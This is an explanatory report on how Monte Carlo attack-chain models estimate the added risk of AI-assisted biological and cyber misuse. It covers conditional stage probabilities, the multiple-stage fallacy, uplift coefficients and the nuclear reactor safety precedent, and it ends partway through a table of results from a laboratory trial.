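# Monte Carlo Attack-Chain Models of AI-Assisted Misuse When the Inputs Are Guesses

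## Risk models for attacks that have no track record

Analysts use attack-chain models to estimate how likely a deliberate harmful act is and how much harm to expect from it. They divide the act into the stages an attacker must complete, assign each stage a probability of success, and multiply those probabilities by the number of attempts and the harm a success would do. Researchers who study AI misuse have adopted the method to estimate how much the yearly probability of a rare catastrophic act rises if an AI system helps people attempt it.

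When an attack has no track record, most of the numbers in a model of its risk are judgements by experts or the analyst. Analysts therefore usually give each input a range instead of a single value. They then run the calculation thousands of times, each time drawing every input at random from its range. This Monte Carlo simulation produces a spread of answers, which only shows how far apart the answers can lie given the input ranges. The simulation adds no information about attackers.

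### The basic equation

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, build risk from three terms: how often someone sets a harmful sequence of events going, the probability that the sequence runs to its end, and the harm that follows. For attacks this becomes

$$R = N \times p \times H$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts per year, $p$ the probability that an attempt succeeds, $H$ the harm per success, and $R$ the expected harm per year. The product $N \times p$ is the expected number of successful attacks in a year. When that number is far below one, it is almost exactly the probability of at least one success that year. (If successes arrive independently at a steady rate, the exact expression is $1 - e^{-Np}$.)

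Here is a small calculation with invented numbers.

| | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts per year ($N$) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Probability that an attempt succeeds ($p$) | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Yearly probability of a successful attack | 0.0005 (1 in 2,000) | 0.0015 (about 1 in 670) |
| Deaths per success ($H$) | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Expected deaths per year ($R$) | 50 | 150 |

The column without AI shows the baseline, the estimated risk when attackers get no meaningful help from AI. Uplift is the change due to AI. In this case, more people try and each attempt is more likely to succeed. The analyst represents uplift by multiplying baseline inputs by uplift coefficients, here 1.5 for attempts and 2 for success. Together, the coefficients triple the yearly probability, so the answer to the original question is a rise of one chance in 1,000.

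The 50 deaths in the last row are an annual average. Nearly every year has no deaths, and about one year in 2,000 has 100,000.

### Why past frequencies cannot supply the inputs

A car insurer estimates probabilities by counting claims. For a catastrophic attack that has never happened, this method gives zero, which is a poor estimate if the true probability is small but not zero. An event with a steady yearly rate $r$ has probability $e^{-rn}$ of not occurring in $n$ years. Suppose there have been no attacks in fifty years. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000 per year, the probability of such a record would be 99.8%. If the rate were 1 in 200, a hundred times higher, the probability would still be 78%. Even a rate of 6% a year would produce fifty years without an attack about one time in twenty. The record therefore puts an upper bound on the rate but does little to show where the rate lies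 below it. Murray and colleagues similarly say that the absence of biological weapons attacks in recent years gives an upper bound, and that little else is available for checking a model against events.

This also assumes that the rate has held steady. AI assistance matters because it might change who attempts an attack and how well they do, and records from before such a change describe a different population of attackers. Cyber crime is a partial exception, since incidents are plentiful. Murray and colleagues started with cyber attacks because they judged that AI was already raising the risk there and that the field could be quantified well. Even so, they found little data on realised harm directly traceable to AI use.

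The risk of an attack with no track record involves two kinds of uncertainty. The first is chance variation. Even if the yearly probability were known to be 1 in 2,000, no one could say whether an attack would come next year, and further study will not change that. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and could be reduced by better evidence. An example is not knowing whether the yearly probability is 1 in 200 or 1 in 20,000.

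Epistemic uncertainty about AI misuse is very large. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, attribute it to the lack of historical data, outside researchers' lack of access to the models, and the way the models are built. Developers use an optimisation procedure to fit billions of internal values to data, so nobody has a blueprint from which to predict behaviour. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues expect this uncertainty to last as long as developers build AI this way. A single figure such as "1 in 2,000" combines epistemic uncertainty with chance, so a reader cannot tell whether the estimator knew the odds or guessed them.

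### The nuclear precedent

Two generations earlier, nuclear engineers also needed the probability of a disaster that had not happened, and their early attempts went badly. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes a 1957 study for which the US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and arrived at roughly one major accident per million reactor-years, while admitting that nobody knew the real figure. According to *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), some of the experts refused to give a number because doing so would lend credence to the idea that such a number could be determined.

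An attempt in the mid-1960s to quantify the risk of a major reactor accident produced two estimates. The first, based on sparse operating data, was at most one accident in 500 years of operation. The second, which combined judgement with failure data, ranged from one in a hundred million to one in ten thousand trillion. The commission's staff decided that the estimates were useless. A few years later, the manufacturer General Electric put the odds of a reactor failing to shut down when it should at less than one in 400 trillion, while the staff put them at one in 1,000.

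In 1972 the commission nevertheless recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate the probability and consequences of a major accident. Stephen Hanauer, the adviser who interviewed him, asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The resulting Reactor Safety Study, usually known by its document number, WASH-1400, was the first full-scale probabilistic risk assessment. It listed the sequences of events that could end in disaster, estimated a probability for each, and worked out the consequences.

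They combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from an initiating event and branches at each safety measure, which either works or fails. In Wellock's example of a parachute jump, the tree branches on whether the main chute opens and then on whether the reserve does. Only the path where both fail ends in a casualty.

A fault tree starts with a failure and works back to its causes, joining them with "and" and "or". For example, a reserve parachute fails if it tangles or doesn't deploy. It fails to deploy only if both the ripcord breaks and the automatic device fails.

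An attack chain is similar to an event tree drawn from the attacker's point of view, where harm results if every stage succeeds.

Both diagrams can understate the risk when failures are linked. If each parachute fails once in 1,000 jumps and the failures are independent, both will fail on the same jump once in a million. If one careless person packed both, they could fail together far more often. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Bartel gives the example of two pumps that break down because of the same bad maintenance.

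The findings of Rasmussen's team surprised the people who had commissioned the study. In May 1973, before he had done much fault-tree work, Rasmussen had roughly estimated for the commission that the probability of a serious accident was one in a million. The draft study of August 1974 put the overall accident probability at one in 17,000, nearly sixty times higher. The main contributors were small coolant leaks, human error and common-cause failures, whereas regulators had been worrying about the sudden rupture of large components.

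The study's executive summary compared reactor accidents with air crashes and other hazards whose frequencies were well known, as if the reactor figures were equally solid. After complaints from Congress, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had by then taken over reactor regulation, asked a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. The panel praised the method and could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it was sure that the error bounds were much too narrow. It blamed thin data, the difficulty of quantifying common-cause failures, and some doubtful statistics. Lewis said in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that Rasmussen's group had greatly understated its uncertainty, but that he had no reason to think it had misjudged the risk in either direction. Analysts at a contracting firm later judged, in Science Applications,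 Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, that the average was most likely twelve times too high and the error bars too small by a factor of 13.

In a policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress in January 1979 (Hendrie, 1979), the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said that it did not regard the overall risk figure as reliable. The same statement supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment. The NRC's instructions allowed staff to use the techniques to compare accident sequences or alternative designs, with some care about whether the things compared were similar enough. But staff could estimate absolute failure probabilities for subsystems only if they had an adequate data base and either quantified the uncertainties or used a deliberately cautious analysis.

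Ten weeks later the reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down after a small loss of coolant and a run of operator errors. *The Reactor Safety Study* (NRC, 2011), a short retrospective, credits the accident with saving the reputation of Rasmussen's study, since his team had named both as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. The study deserves modest credit because its ranking of causes held up. Bartel points out, however, that the team did not predict the actual sequence, in which operators switched off pumps they needed, and that it had analysed a different reactor design. The commission's confidence in the method grew after the accident, and in 1995 the NRC adopted a policy of increasing its use in all regulatory matters, as far as methods and data allowed.

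People who want to quantify AI risk often cite this history, and it partly supports them, because writing the sequences down and attaching numbers to them changed what experts believed about reactors even though the numbers were poor. But Rasmussen had failure records for many of the valves and pumps in his fault trees. A modeller of AI-assisted attacks has almost no comparable data and must also account for attackers changing their plans, a problem that earlier models of terrorism risk had already faced. By the standard the NRC set in 1979, such a modeller might be able to say which stage of an attack matters most, but could not claim that the yearly probability is 1 in 670.

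### Why a test score is not yet a risk estimate

AI developers do have plentiful data from one source, tests of their own models. A capability test measures what a model can do under set conditions, such as what share of a fixed list of problems it solves or how much better people perform a task with its help. Murray and colleagues describe the leading developers' safety frameworks as setting capability thresholds and attaching precautions to each threshold. Touzet and colleagues object that a capability is a source of risk, not the risk itself, so a test score should be an input to a risk model.

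A test score can't be used to estimate how many people will attempt an attack, which targets they will choose, or how much harm a success would do. At best it helps estimate $p$ in the basic equation, and only loosely, because the same score can correspond to very different increases in the chance of success. Suppose a model performs one stage of an attack flawlessly in every test. If attackers without AI already got through that stage nine times in ten, flawless help raises the probability that the whole attack succeeds by about 11%, with everything else unchanged. If they got through one time in twenty, the same help could multiply that probability by twenty.

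A benchmark (a standard set of scored tasks) is a proxy, and success on it may reflect several abilities, some of them irrelevant to the attack. Work on the rest of the path to harm is at an early stage. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, call the frameworks for anticipating misuse immature and report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways others could misuse their systems.

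Other industries set limits on outcomes. Murray and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. They would like AI risk claims to take a similar form, for example 90% confidence that an AI model with a given benchmark score implies more than $1 billion in expected annual damage. They add that a numerical claim, unlike "significantly higher risk", can be shown to be wrong. If a risk model predicts ten times the damage and yearly losses do not change, someone should revise it. This check works much less well for catastrophes than for harms that occur every year, because a tenfold rise from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 2,000 would not be observable for centuries.

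To turn a score into a risk estimate, somebody has to judge how much the tested ability changes each input. Modellers usually ask experts. Where there is no evidence on individual stages, an analyst may choose a single uplift coefficient and apply it to all of them. That coefficient is a hyperparameter, a setting that governs several inputs at once, so one guess affects every stage of the chain.

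## How an attack is divided into stages

Few people can sensibly estimate $p$, the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, because hardly anyone knows about every part of an attack. A microbiologist may be able to estimate how often novices fail at laboratory work but not how often the police uncover a plot. Dividing the attempt into stages lets each expert judge the part they know. The product of the stage probabilities equals $p$ only if each is the probability of completing that stage given that all earlier stages succeeded. The estimate also depends on how the analyst divides the attempt into stages.

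### The chain rule

For an attack with $n$ stages,

$$P(\text{success}) = P(S_1) \times P(S_2 \mid S_1) \times \dots \times P(S_n \mid S_1, \dots, S_{n-1})$$

where $S_i$ means that stage $i$ succeeds and the vertical bar means "given that". This is the chain rule of probability. Each factor is a stage probability, the chance that a stage succeeds given that all earlier stages succeeded. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use the rule for cyber attacks and point out that it needs no Markov assumption. In other words, the chance of passing a stage may depend on everything that happened before it, and the formula still holds exactly.

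Multiplying the stage probabilities gives the wrong success rate if someone replaces the conditional probabilities with averages over all attackers. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and pass each of four stages with probability 0.9, while the other half are unskilled and pass each with probability 0.1. The average at each stage is 0.5, so multiplying the averages gives $0.5^4$, or about 0.06. But about 0.66 of the skilled attackers pass all four stages ($0.9^4$), and almost none of the unskilled do ($0.1^4$). The true success rate is therefore about 0.33, more than five times the figure from the averages.

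The averages are wrong because every stage eliminates unskilled attackers, so those who reach the later stages are more skilled on average than those who started.

| Stage | Skilled share of those who reach it | Chance of passing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.82 |
| 3 | 98.8% | 0.89 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 0.90 |

Multiplying the last column gives 0.33, the true success rate. An expert estimating stage 4 has to picture an attacker who has already passed three difficult stages and is therefore almost certainly skilled. An expert who pictures the average attacker instead will say 0.5, which is too low. The error grows with the length of the chain. With ten stages and the same two groups, multiplying the averages gives about 0.001, while the true rate is 0.17, nearly 180 times as high.

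Ignoring dependence between stages can also make the estimate too high. Suppose half of attackers use a quick, noisy method that passes the first of two stages with probability 0.9 but alerts the defenders, so it passes the second with probability only 0.1. The other half work slowly, and their probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying the average probabilities for the two stages gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, but the true success rate is 0.09. In most attacks, though, differences in skill seem likely to matter more, and ignoring those makes the estimate too low.

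One remedy is to build a separate chain for each kind of attacker and combine the results at the end. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) do roughly this in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They define each scenario by attacker, target and method, and rank attackers on a five-level scale that runs from hobbyists to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Skill still varies within a level, so some of the problem remains. Anterola and colleagues also sort attackers into five tiers, but they acknowledge that their stage probabilities are not conditioned on tier and that they neglect correlation between stages. Their formula is exact, but the probabilities they use may not be the conditional ones it requires.

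### Several methods, several tries

An attacker can often complete a stage by more than one method. Murray, Quarks and colleagues distinguish three ways of combining the methods. AND means the attacker needs all of them to work. OR means the attacker can try them all in the same attack and needs only one to work. CHOICE means the attacker can try only one, and it has to work. For two methods that work with probabilities 0.3 and 0.4, the three ways give these results:

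| Rule | Calculation | Chance of passing the stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AND | 0.3 × 0.4 | 0.12 |
| OR | 1 − (0.7 × 0.6) | 0.58 |
| CHOICE | the chance for whichever method the attacker picks | 0.3 or 0.4 |

The OR calculation works out the chance that both methods fail and subtracts it from one. Like the AND calculation, it assumes that the methods succeed or fail independently. If one strong defence can block both, so that the weaker method never works when the better one has failed, the OR figure drops to 0.4 and the second method adds nothing. This is the same common-cause failure as in the reactor studies, except that here the shared cause hurts the attacker.

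Choosing between OR and CHOICE requires a judgement about the attacker's situation. OR applies if the attacker can fail quietly and try again, and CHOICE applies if the first failure would use up the money or bring the police. In the example, using OR instead of CHOICE raises the stage probability from at most 0.4 to 0.58.

Retries follow the same arithmetic as OR. If a single try succeeds with probability 0.2, five independent tries succeed at least once with probability

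$$1 - 0.8^5 = 0.67$$

The effect of repeated tries depends on whether they are independent. A 0.2 chance of success might mean that luck decides each try, so trying again raises the attacker's overall chance. It could also mean that one attacker in five has the necessary skill and always succeeds, while the other four never will. In that case, the chance of success after five tries is still 0.2. Most real stages probably lie between these cases, and an expert who reports "20%" has not said which is closer.

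The chance of success also depends heavily on whether a failure sends the attacker back to the beginning. If an attack has four stages, each with a 0.2 chance of success per try, a single run through the chain succeeds with probability 0.0016. Five complete runs, each starting from scratch, raise the chance to 0.008. If the attacker instead keeps earlier progress and gets five tries at each stage, the chance is 0.20, about 25 times higher. An analyst therefore needs to state whether a stage probability refers to one try or to all the tries the attacker can make before giving up. If $N$, the number of attempts per year, already counts every fresh start, the success probability $p$ should not allow for them too, because that would count them twice.

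When an attack uses the same kind of step more than once, Murray, Quarks and colleagues ask experts for one joint probability that covers every use. They describe this as trading accuracy for simplicity. An attacker who has found a way to move from one machine to another can often reuse it, so later uses are more likely to succeed than the first, and a single number doesn't show that difference.

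### Where the list of stages comes from

Modellers usually start from an existing template, which for biological attacks is usually the biorisk chain. Sandberg and Nelson (2020) used this chain in *Who Should We Fear More* to ask whether the many attackers with few resources or the few with large resources pose the greater danger. In their model, an actor must complete every stage. The chance of passing a stage rises with the actor's "power" along an S-shaped curve, from close to zero for weak actors to close to one for strong ones. Actor power follows a power law, with a great many weak actors and very few strong ones.

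Sandberg and Nelson found that an attack, if one occurred, would probably come from a powerful actor, even though there are many more weak ones. But as the number of stages falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source.

Shortening an attack chain helps the least capable actors most. Suppose 10,000 weak actors pass each stage with probability 0.1, and 10 strong actors pass each stage with probability 0.9. Over six stages, the weak group produces 0.01 successes on average and the strong group about 5. Over three stages, the weak group produces 10 and the strong group about 7. Removing three stages therefore multiplies the weak group's successes by 1,000 and the strong group's by less than 1.4.

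Sandberg and Nelson found that when the stages differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on actors. Suppose one stage has a 0.01 probability of success and five others have 0.9 each. Making all five easier stages certain multiplies the overall chance of success by 1.7, while raising the hard stage to 0.9 multiplies it by 90.

Later papers divide the biorisk chain differently. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) has six stages: forming the intent, making a plan, obtaining biological data, making the agent, testing it and releasing it. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) use seven in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*. They concluded that ESM3, an AI model for designing proteins, could make four of the seven easier for an attacker. They expressed their judgements in words such as "realistic possibility" to avoid suggesting more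 precision than they had.

Qureshi and colleagues argue that easing several stages effectively shortens the chain, which by Sandberg and Nelson's result would favour weaker actors. The argument is sound, but a count of four eased stages out of seven does not show how large the effect is. If the hardest stage is among the other three, easing the four may change little.

Cyber modellers have a more detailed template in ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' behaviour published by the American non-profit MITRE. It lists 14 tactics, which are objectives such as gaining initial access or taking data out of a network. Each tactic includes techniques, the specific methods of achieving it. Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain is a common alternative, but Murray, Quarks and colleagues preferred ATT&CK because its longer list can describe both simple attacks and elaborate attacks by states.

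They also considered attack trees, which are diagrams of the alternative series of steps an attacker could take to reach a goal, but decided against them. An attack tree describes a particular network, and no single network can represent all the others. Data on specific set-ups is also sparse, and experts might have had to estimate more probabilities than they feasibly could.

The tactics in ATT&CK don't form a chain, because attackers may use them in a different order, repeat some and skip others. To build a chain for each scenario, Murray, Quarks and colleagues went through the 14 tactics and dropped any whose failure would not clearly defeat the whole attack. They sometimes gave the preparatory tactics, reconnaissance and gathering resources, a 100% probability of success, reasoning that an attacker who fails at these never starts, which reduces the number of attempts rather than the chance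 that an attempt succeeds. They sometimes did the same for evading defences, because experts who estimate the chance of, say, getting into a network have already allowed for the chance of being caught, and a separate stage for evasion would count it twice.

The modelers split a tactic into techniques only when tests measure AI ability differently for different techniques, and they kept only the techniques essential to the scenario. They left a tactic whole if it nearly always succeeds, since splitting it would add work and barely change the result. They also left it whole if nobody knows how the attacker would proceed, as is often the case with state attackers, because the extra detail would be speculation.

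At the other extreme, an analyst can use very few stages. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues describe a proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) that has three factors: the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. The analyst then has only three numbers to estimate, but each is nearly as hard to judge as $p$.

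### The multiple-stage fallacy

Dividing the same attack into more stages can lower its estimated probability of success, although in principle the number of stages should make no difference. If an analyst splits a stage with probability 0.8 into two equally likely stages, each must have a probability of about 0.89 to keep the product at 0.8. People who estimate the two separately may not make this adjustment. Five stages at 0.8 give an overall probability of 0.33. If the analyst splits each one in two and the experts still answer 0.8 every time, the ten stages give 0.11, a third of the original estimate.

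The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem the multiple-stage fallacy in early 2016. His main example, according to the wiki article *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver divided Trump's path into six stages, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages, and prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 75%, while Silver's figures for the last two stages implied at most 25%.

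Trump's success does not by itself show that 2% was a bad forecast, since unlikely things sometimes happen. The wiki article concedes that a low figure might have been reasonable in advance, but objects to the 50% figures for the last two stages. A candidate who had already survived four stages was evidently stronger than Silver had thought, so the later probabilities should have been much higher. This is the same problem as in the mixed-skill example, with one candidate of unknown strength in place of two groups of attackers.

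The blog post *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes three reasons Yudkowsky gave for why such estimates come out too low. First, people multiply unconditional probabilities instead of conditional ones. Even those who know better do not adjust enough, because imagining that four surprising things have happened changes one's mind much less than seeing them happen. Second, people forget that there may be other ways to reach a stage, so some of the listed events need not occur. Third, people prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list will drive almost any estimate towards zero. A person who wants a low answer will be tempted to add stages. Yudkowsky called this way of reasoning "a doomed methodology" and concluded that nobody should use it.

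Yudkowsky had singled out jefftk's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing bodies in the hope of later revival) will work as an egregious case. jefftk replied that his probabilities had been conditional all along. He had also looked for other routes to revival and thought them too unlikely to matter. He accepted that it is very hard to imagine being in a world where the earlier stages have succeeded, which is a reason to take such predictions less seriously. He also admitted that the first version of his model had so many categories for "other" failures that together they came to a 75% chance of failing. An analyst could easily repeat this mistake in an attack chain by adding a little to every stage's chance of failure for whatever else might go wrong.

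As evidence that the method can work, jefftk cited conversion funnels, in which a business estimates how many people will pass each step toward a result such as a purchase. He said these estimates do much better than guessing the overall rate. The comparison gives only limited support for multiplying stages in an attack model, because a business can usually count how many people pass each step and correct its estimates within weeks, while someone modeling a catastrophic attack doesn't have those counts.

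The chain rule is a theorem, so the dispute is about whether people can supply the numbers it needs. Two of Yudkowsky's complaints have fairly direct remedies. An interviewer can ask for conditional estimates: "Suppose an attacker has completed the first three stages. What sort of person or group is this likely to be, and how likely are they to complete the fourth?" An analyst can also model alternative routes with OR or with separate chains. The preference for middling probabilities is harder to correct. To give a ten-stage attack an overall chance of 0.8, experts would have to average about 0.98 per stage, and many would feel that was overconfident. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) goes further and claims that multiplying gives systematically low answers even when the probabilities are conditional. The post gives 75% confidence that its claims are largely correct.

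Modelers can check the stage probabilities by also asking experts for the overall probability of success and comparing it with the product of the stages. If an expert's stage probabilities multiply to one in 1,000 but the same expert thinks one attempt in 50 would succeed, at least one of the answers is wrong. The comparison doesn't show which, but modelers can then ask the expert about the difference. For some cyber attacks, they can also compare the product with how often AI systems complete a whole simulated attack.

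Adding alternative routes can introduce the opposite error, which TFD, in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, calls a kind of reverse multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose an attack has ten independent routes, each with a true chance of 1%. The chance that at least one works is just under 10%. If cautious experts give each route 10% because they hesitate to go lower, the estimate rises to 65%. TFD observes that people rarely write this calculation down. They just call the case disjunctive, meaning that many separate paths lead to the same outcome, and the overestimate stays implicit. The same reluctance to give extreme probabilities therefore lowers the estimate for a long chain and raises it for a long list of alternatives, and it is difficult to know in advance which effect will be larger in a model that has both.

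### What a chain leaves out

A chain normally allows only success or failure at each stage. Murray, Quarks and colleagues note that this ignores degrees of success, such as an intruder who takes some of the data but not all of it. Counting partial results as failures leaves out the harm they do, while counting them as successes assigns them the full value of $H$, the harm per success. A chain of required stages also cannot represent a step that helps an attacker but isn't necessary.

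Omitting a route always lowers the estimate. If the modelled chain succeeds 1% of the time and an omitted route would succeed 2% of the time, the estimate could leave out most of the risk. Anterola and colleagues deal with this by adding up expected harm over several pathways, each with its own number of attempts, but that covers only the pathways someone has thought of. Attackers may also change plans when they meet an obstacle, which a fixed chain cannot represent.

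Some attackers skip stages. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* warns that a real scenario may not include every stage of the biorisk chain, and that using one chain for all scenarios may oversimplify them. It still assumes the same stages with and without AI, on the grounds that the tools of 2024 could not reliably replace a stage or make a later one unnecessary. That assumption needs rechecking as the tools improve. Qureshi and colleagues describe the two main effects of new technology as making stages easier and bypassing them.

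When attackers can skip a stage, the analyst sets its probability to 1. If an attack has six stages, each with a 0.5 chance of success, the overall chance is 1.6%, and making two stages unnecessary raises it to 6.3%. If only some attackers can skip those stages, the analyst needs a separate chain for that group, for the same reason that skilled and unskilled attackers need separate chains.

The success probability $p$ and the harm $H$ can also depend on each other. A more ambitious attack is less likely to succeed but will do more harm if it does. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* adds that a more severe outbreak may provoke a stronger public health response, which would offset part of the extra harm. If an analyst takes $p$ from an easy version of an attack and $H$ from a devastating one, the product combines values that no single attack would have.

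## How AI assistance enters the model: uplift coefficients

The uplift coefficients in the report's first example multiplied the baseline inputs. An analyst can also express AI's help in other forms, and the choice affects the result. For example, two analysts who agree that AI "doubles" an attacker's chances will calculate different risks if one means the probability and the other means the odds.

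### Four forms of uplift

Suppose an attacker without AI passes a stage with probability $p$. An analyst can represent AI's help by multiplying $p$ by a coefficient, by adding percentage points to it, or by multiplying its odds. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, $p/(1-p)$, so a probability of 0.6 means odds of 1.5. If a coefficient $w$ multiplies the odds, the new probability is

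$$p' = \frac{wp}{1 - p + wp}$$

Here are the three forms applied to five baselines:

| Baseline | Probability doubled | 10 points added | Odds doubled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.101 | 0.002 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.095 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | impossible (1.2) | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | impossible (1.8) | 1.00 | 0.947 |

An uplift coefficient can multiply a probability, multiply its odds, or add percentage points to it. Doubling a probability of 0.6 gives 1.2, which is impossible, while doubling its odds gives a probability of 0.75. For very small probabilities, the two multipliers give almost the same result. Adding points is a problem when the baseline is low, since adding 10 points to a baseline of 0.1% multiplies it by 101. Each form is an assumption about how the same help would affect attackers with different baselines, and none is right in general.

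Published uplift figures are easy to misread. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that biology novices with access to large language models were "4.16× more accurate" than novices with only the internet. The 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, about 3.4 times the baseline. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), repeats the "4.16 times more accurate" without saying that it refers to odds. An analyst who multiplied a stage probability of 0.25 by that figure would get 1.04, which is impossible for a probability. Multiplying the odds by 4.16 gives a probability of 0.58.

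The fourth form of coefficient changes $N$, the number of attempts per year, or the number of attackers capable of making an attempt. Neither number is capped at 1 as a probability is, but raising $N$ can also change $p$. Suppose ten attempts a year each have a 1% chance of success, and AI attracts 90 more attempts by weaker attackers with a 0.1% chance each. Attempts rise tenfold, but expected successes rise only from 0.10 to 0.19 a year, because the average chance of success falls to 0.19%. An analyst who multiplied $N$ by ten and left $p$ alone would predict 1.0 successes a year, about five times too many.

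If AI teaches some would-be attackers a skill they lacked, the analyst can either count them as newly capable attackers in $N$ or raise the probability of the stage that needs the skill. Doing both would count the same help twice.

### One coefficient for every stage

If an analyst multiplies the probabilities of $k$ stages by the same uplift coefficient $u$, the probability that the whole attack succeeds rises by a factor of

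$$u \times u \times \dots \times u = u^k$$

A coefficient of 1.5 over three stages therefore multiplies the risk by about 3.4. Small differences in this hyperparameter compound as the number of stages grows:

| Coefficient per stage | 3 stages | 6 stages | 10 stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 6.2 |
| 1.5 | 3.4 | 11.4 | 57.7 |
| 2 | 8 | 64 | 1,024 |

If one expert estimates an uplift coefficient of 1.2 per stage and another estimates 1.5, the difference compounds to a factor of about nine over ten stages. A simulation also produces a wider spread of results when it draws one shared coefficient for all stages than when it draws a separate one for each.

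The total uplift depends on how finely the analyst divides the attack. If the analyst splits each of three stages in two and keeps the baseline probability the same, a coefficient of $u = 1.5$ per stage produces a total uplift of 11.4 instead of 3.4, even though nothing about the attacker or the AI has changed. To keep the total at 3.4, the analyst would have to lower the coefficient to about 1.22, the square root of 1.5. A value of $u$ therefore means little without the list of stages it belongs to. Estimating the total first and working backwards can be safer. For example, a threefold uplift over six stages needs a coefficient of 1.2 per stage.

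The formula $u^k$ also fails when the coefficient would push a stage's probability above 1. Suppose three stages have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the coefficient is 1.5. The formula gives a total uplift of about 3.4, but the first stage's probability would rise to 1.35. The analyst has to cap it at 1, which reduces the total uplift to 2.5. The total also depends on what the coefficient multiplies. If it multiplies each stage's odds instead of its probability, the probabilities become 0.93, 0.60 and 0.14, and the total uplift is about 1.8.

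A coefficient on the odds never pushes a probability past 1, and it has less effect on the probability of stages that attackers already pass easily. Those are good reasons to apply a coefficient shared across stages to the odds, but they don't show that AI improves the odds of every stage equally.

### Easy stages and hard stages

One argument for keeping uplift coefficients low is that AI helps mostly with finding information and planning, which matters little because the hardest part of a biological attack is laboratory work that people learn by doing. The strength of this argument depends on what makes the laboratory work hard. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, divides tacit knowledge, which people seldom write down, into several types. AI may do little for physical skill, such as handling a pipette, but it could more easily supply undocumented tweaks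 to a procedure that an expert could put into words, or knowledge that a team normally pools from several fields.

Because the model multiplies the stage probabilities together, raising any one of them by 10% raises the product by 10%, whether the stage was easy or hard. Hard stages have more room to rise, however, since a stage already at 0.9 can improve by a factor of at most 1.11.

Help with stages other than the hardest matters little if those stages are already easy, but it can matter a lot if they are not. If a chain has one stage with a success probability of 0.01 and two with 0.1, perfect help with the two easier stages raises the chain's chance of success a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.01. It can go no higher without help on the hardest stage, because a chain cannot succeed more often than its least likely stage. Whether people call this help minor may depend on whether they look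 at the final 1% chance or the hundredfold increase.

When attackers differ in skill, multiplying the overall success rate by the uplift at one stage can greatly overstate AI's effect. In the previous section's example, half the attackers are skilled (0.9 at each of four stages) and half are unskilled (0.1 at each). If AI raises the unskilled attackers to 0.9 at the first stage only, the average probability of passing that stage rises from 0.5 to 0.9, a ratio of 1.8. Multiplying the overall success rate by 1.8 would raise it from 0.33 to 0.59. The actual rate rises only from 0.3281 to 0.3285, because nearly all the attackers AI helped through the first stage fail at the next three. Average pass rates at the later stages fall when AI lets weaker attackers reach them, and a model that changes only the assisted stage leaves this out.

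### A randomised trial in a laboratory

The best public evidence on physical work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks without instruction, using harmless materials. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off, and 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

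The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the LLM group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, giving a ratio of success rates of 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

The results for individual tasks are more informative, and they also show that the forms of uplift give conflicting results on real data. The success rates and odds ratios here follow from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues report.

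| Task | Internet only | With LLMs | Points added | Ratio | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 4.2 | 1.05 | 1.30 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.6 | 1.25 | 1.79 |
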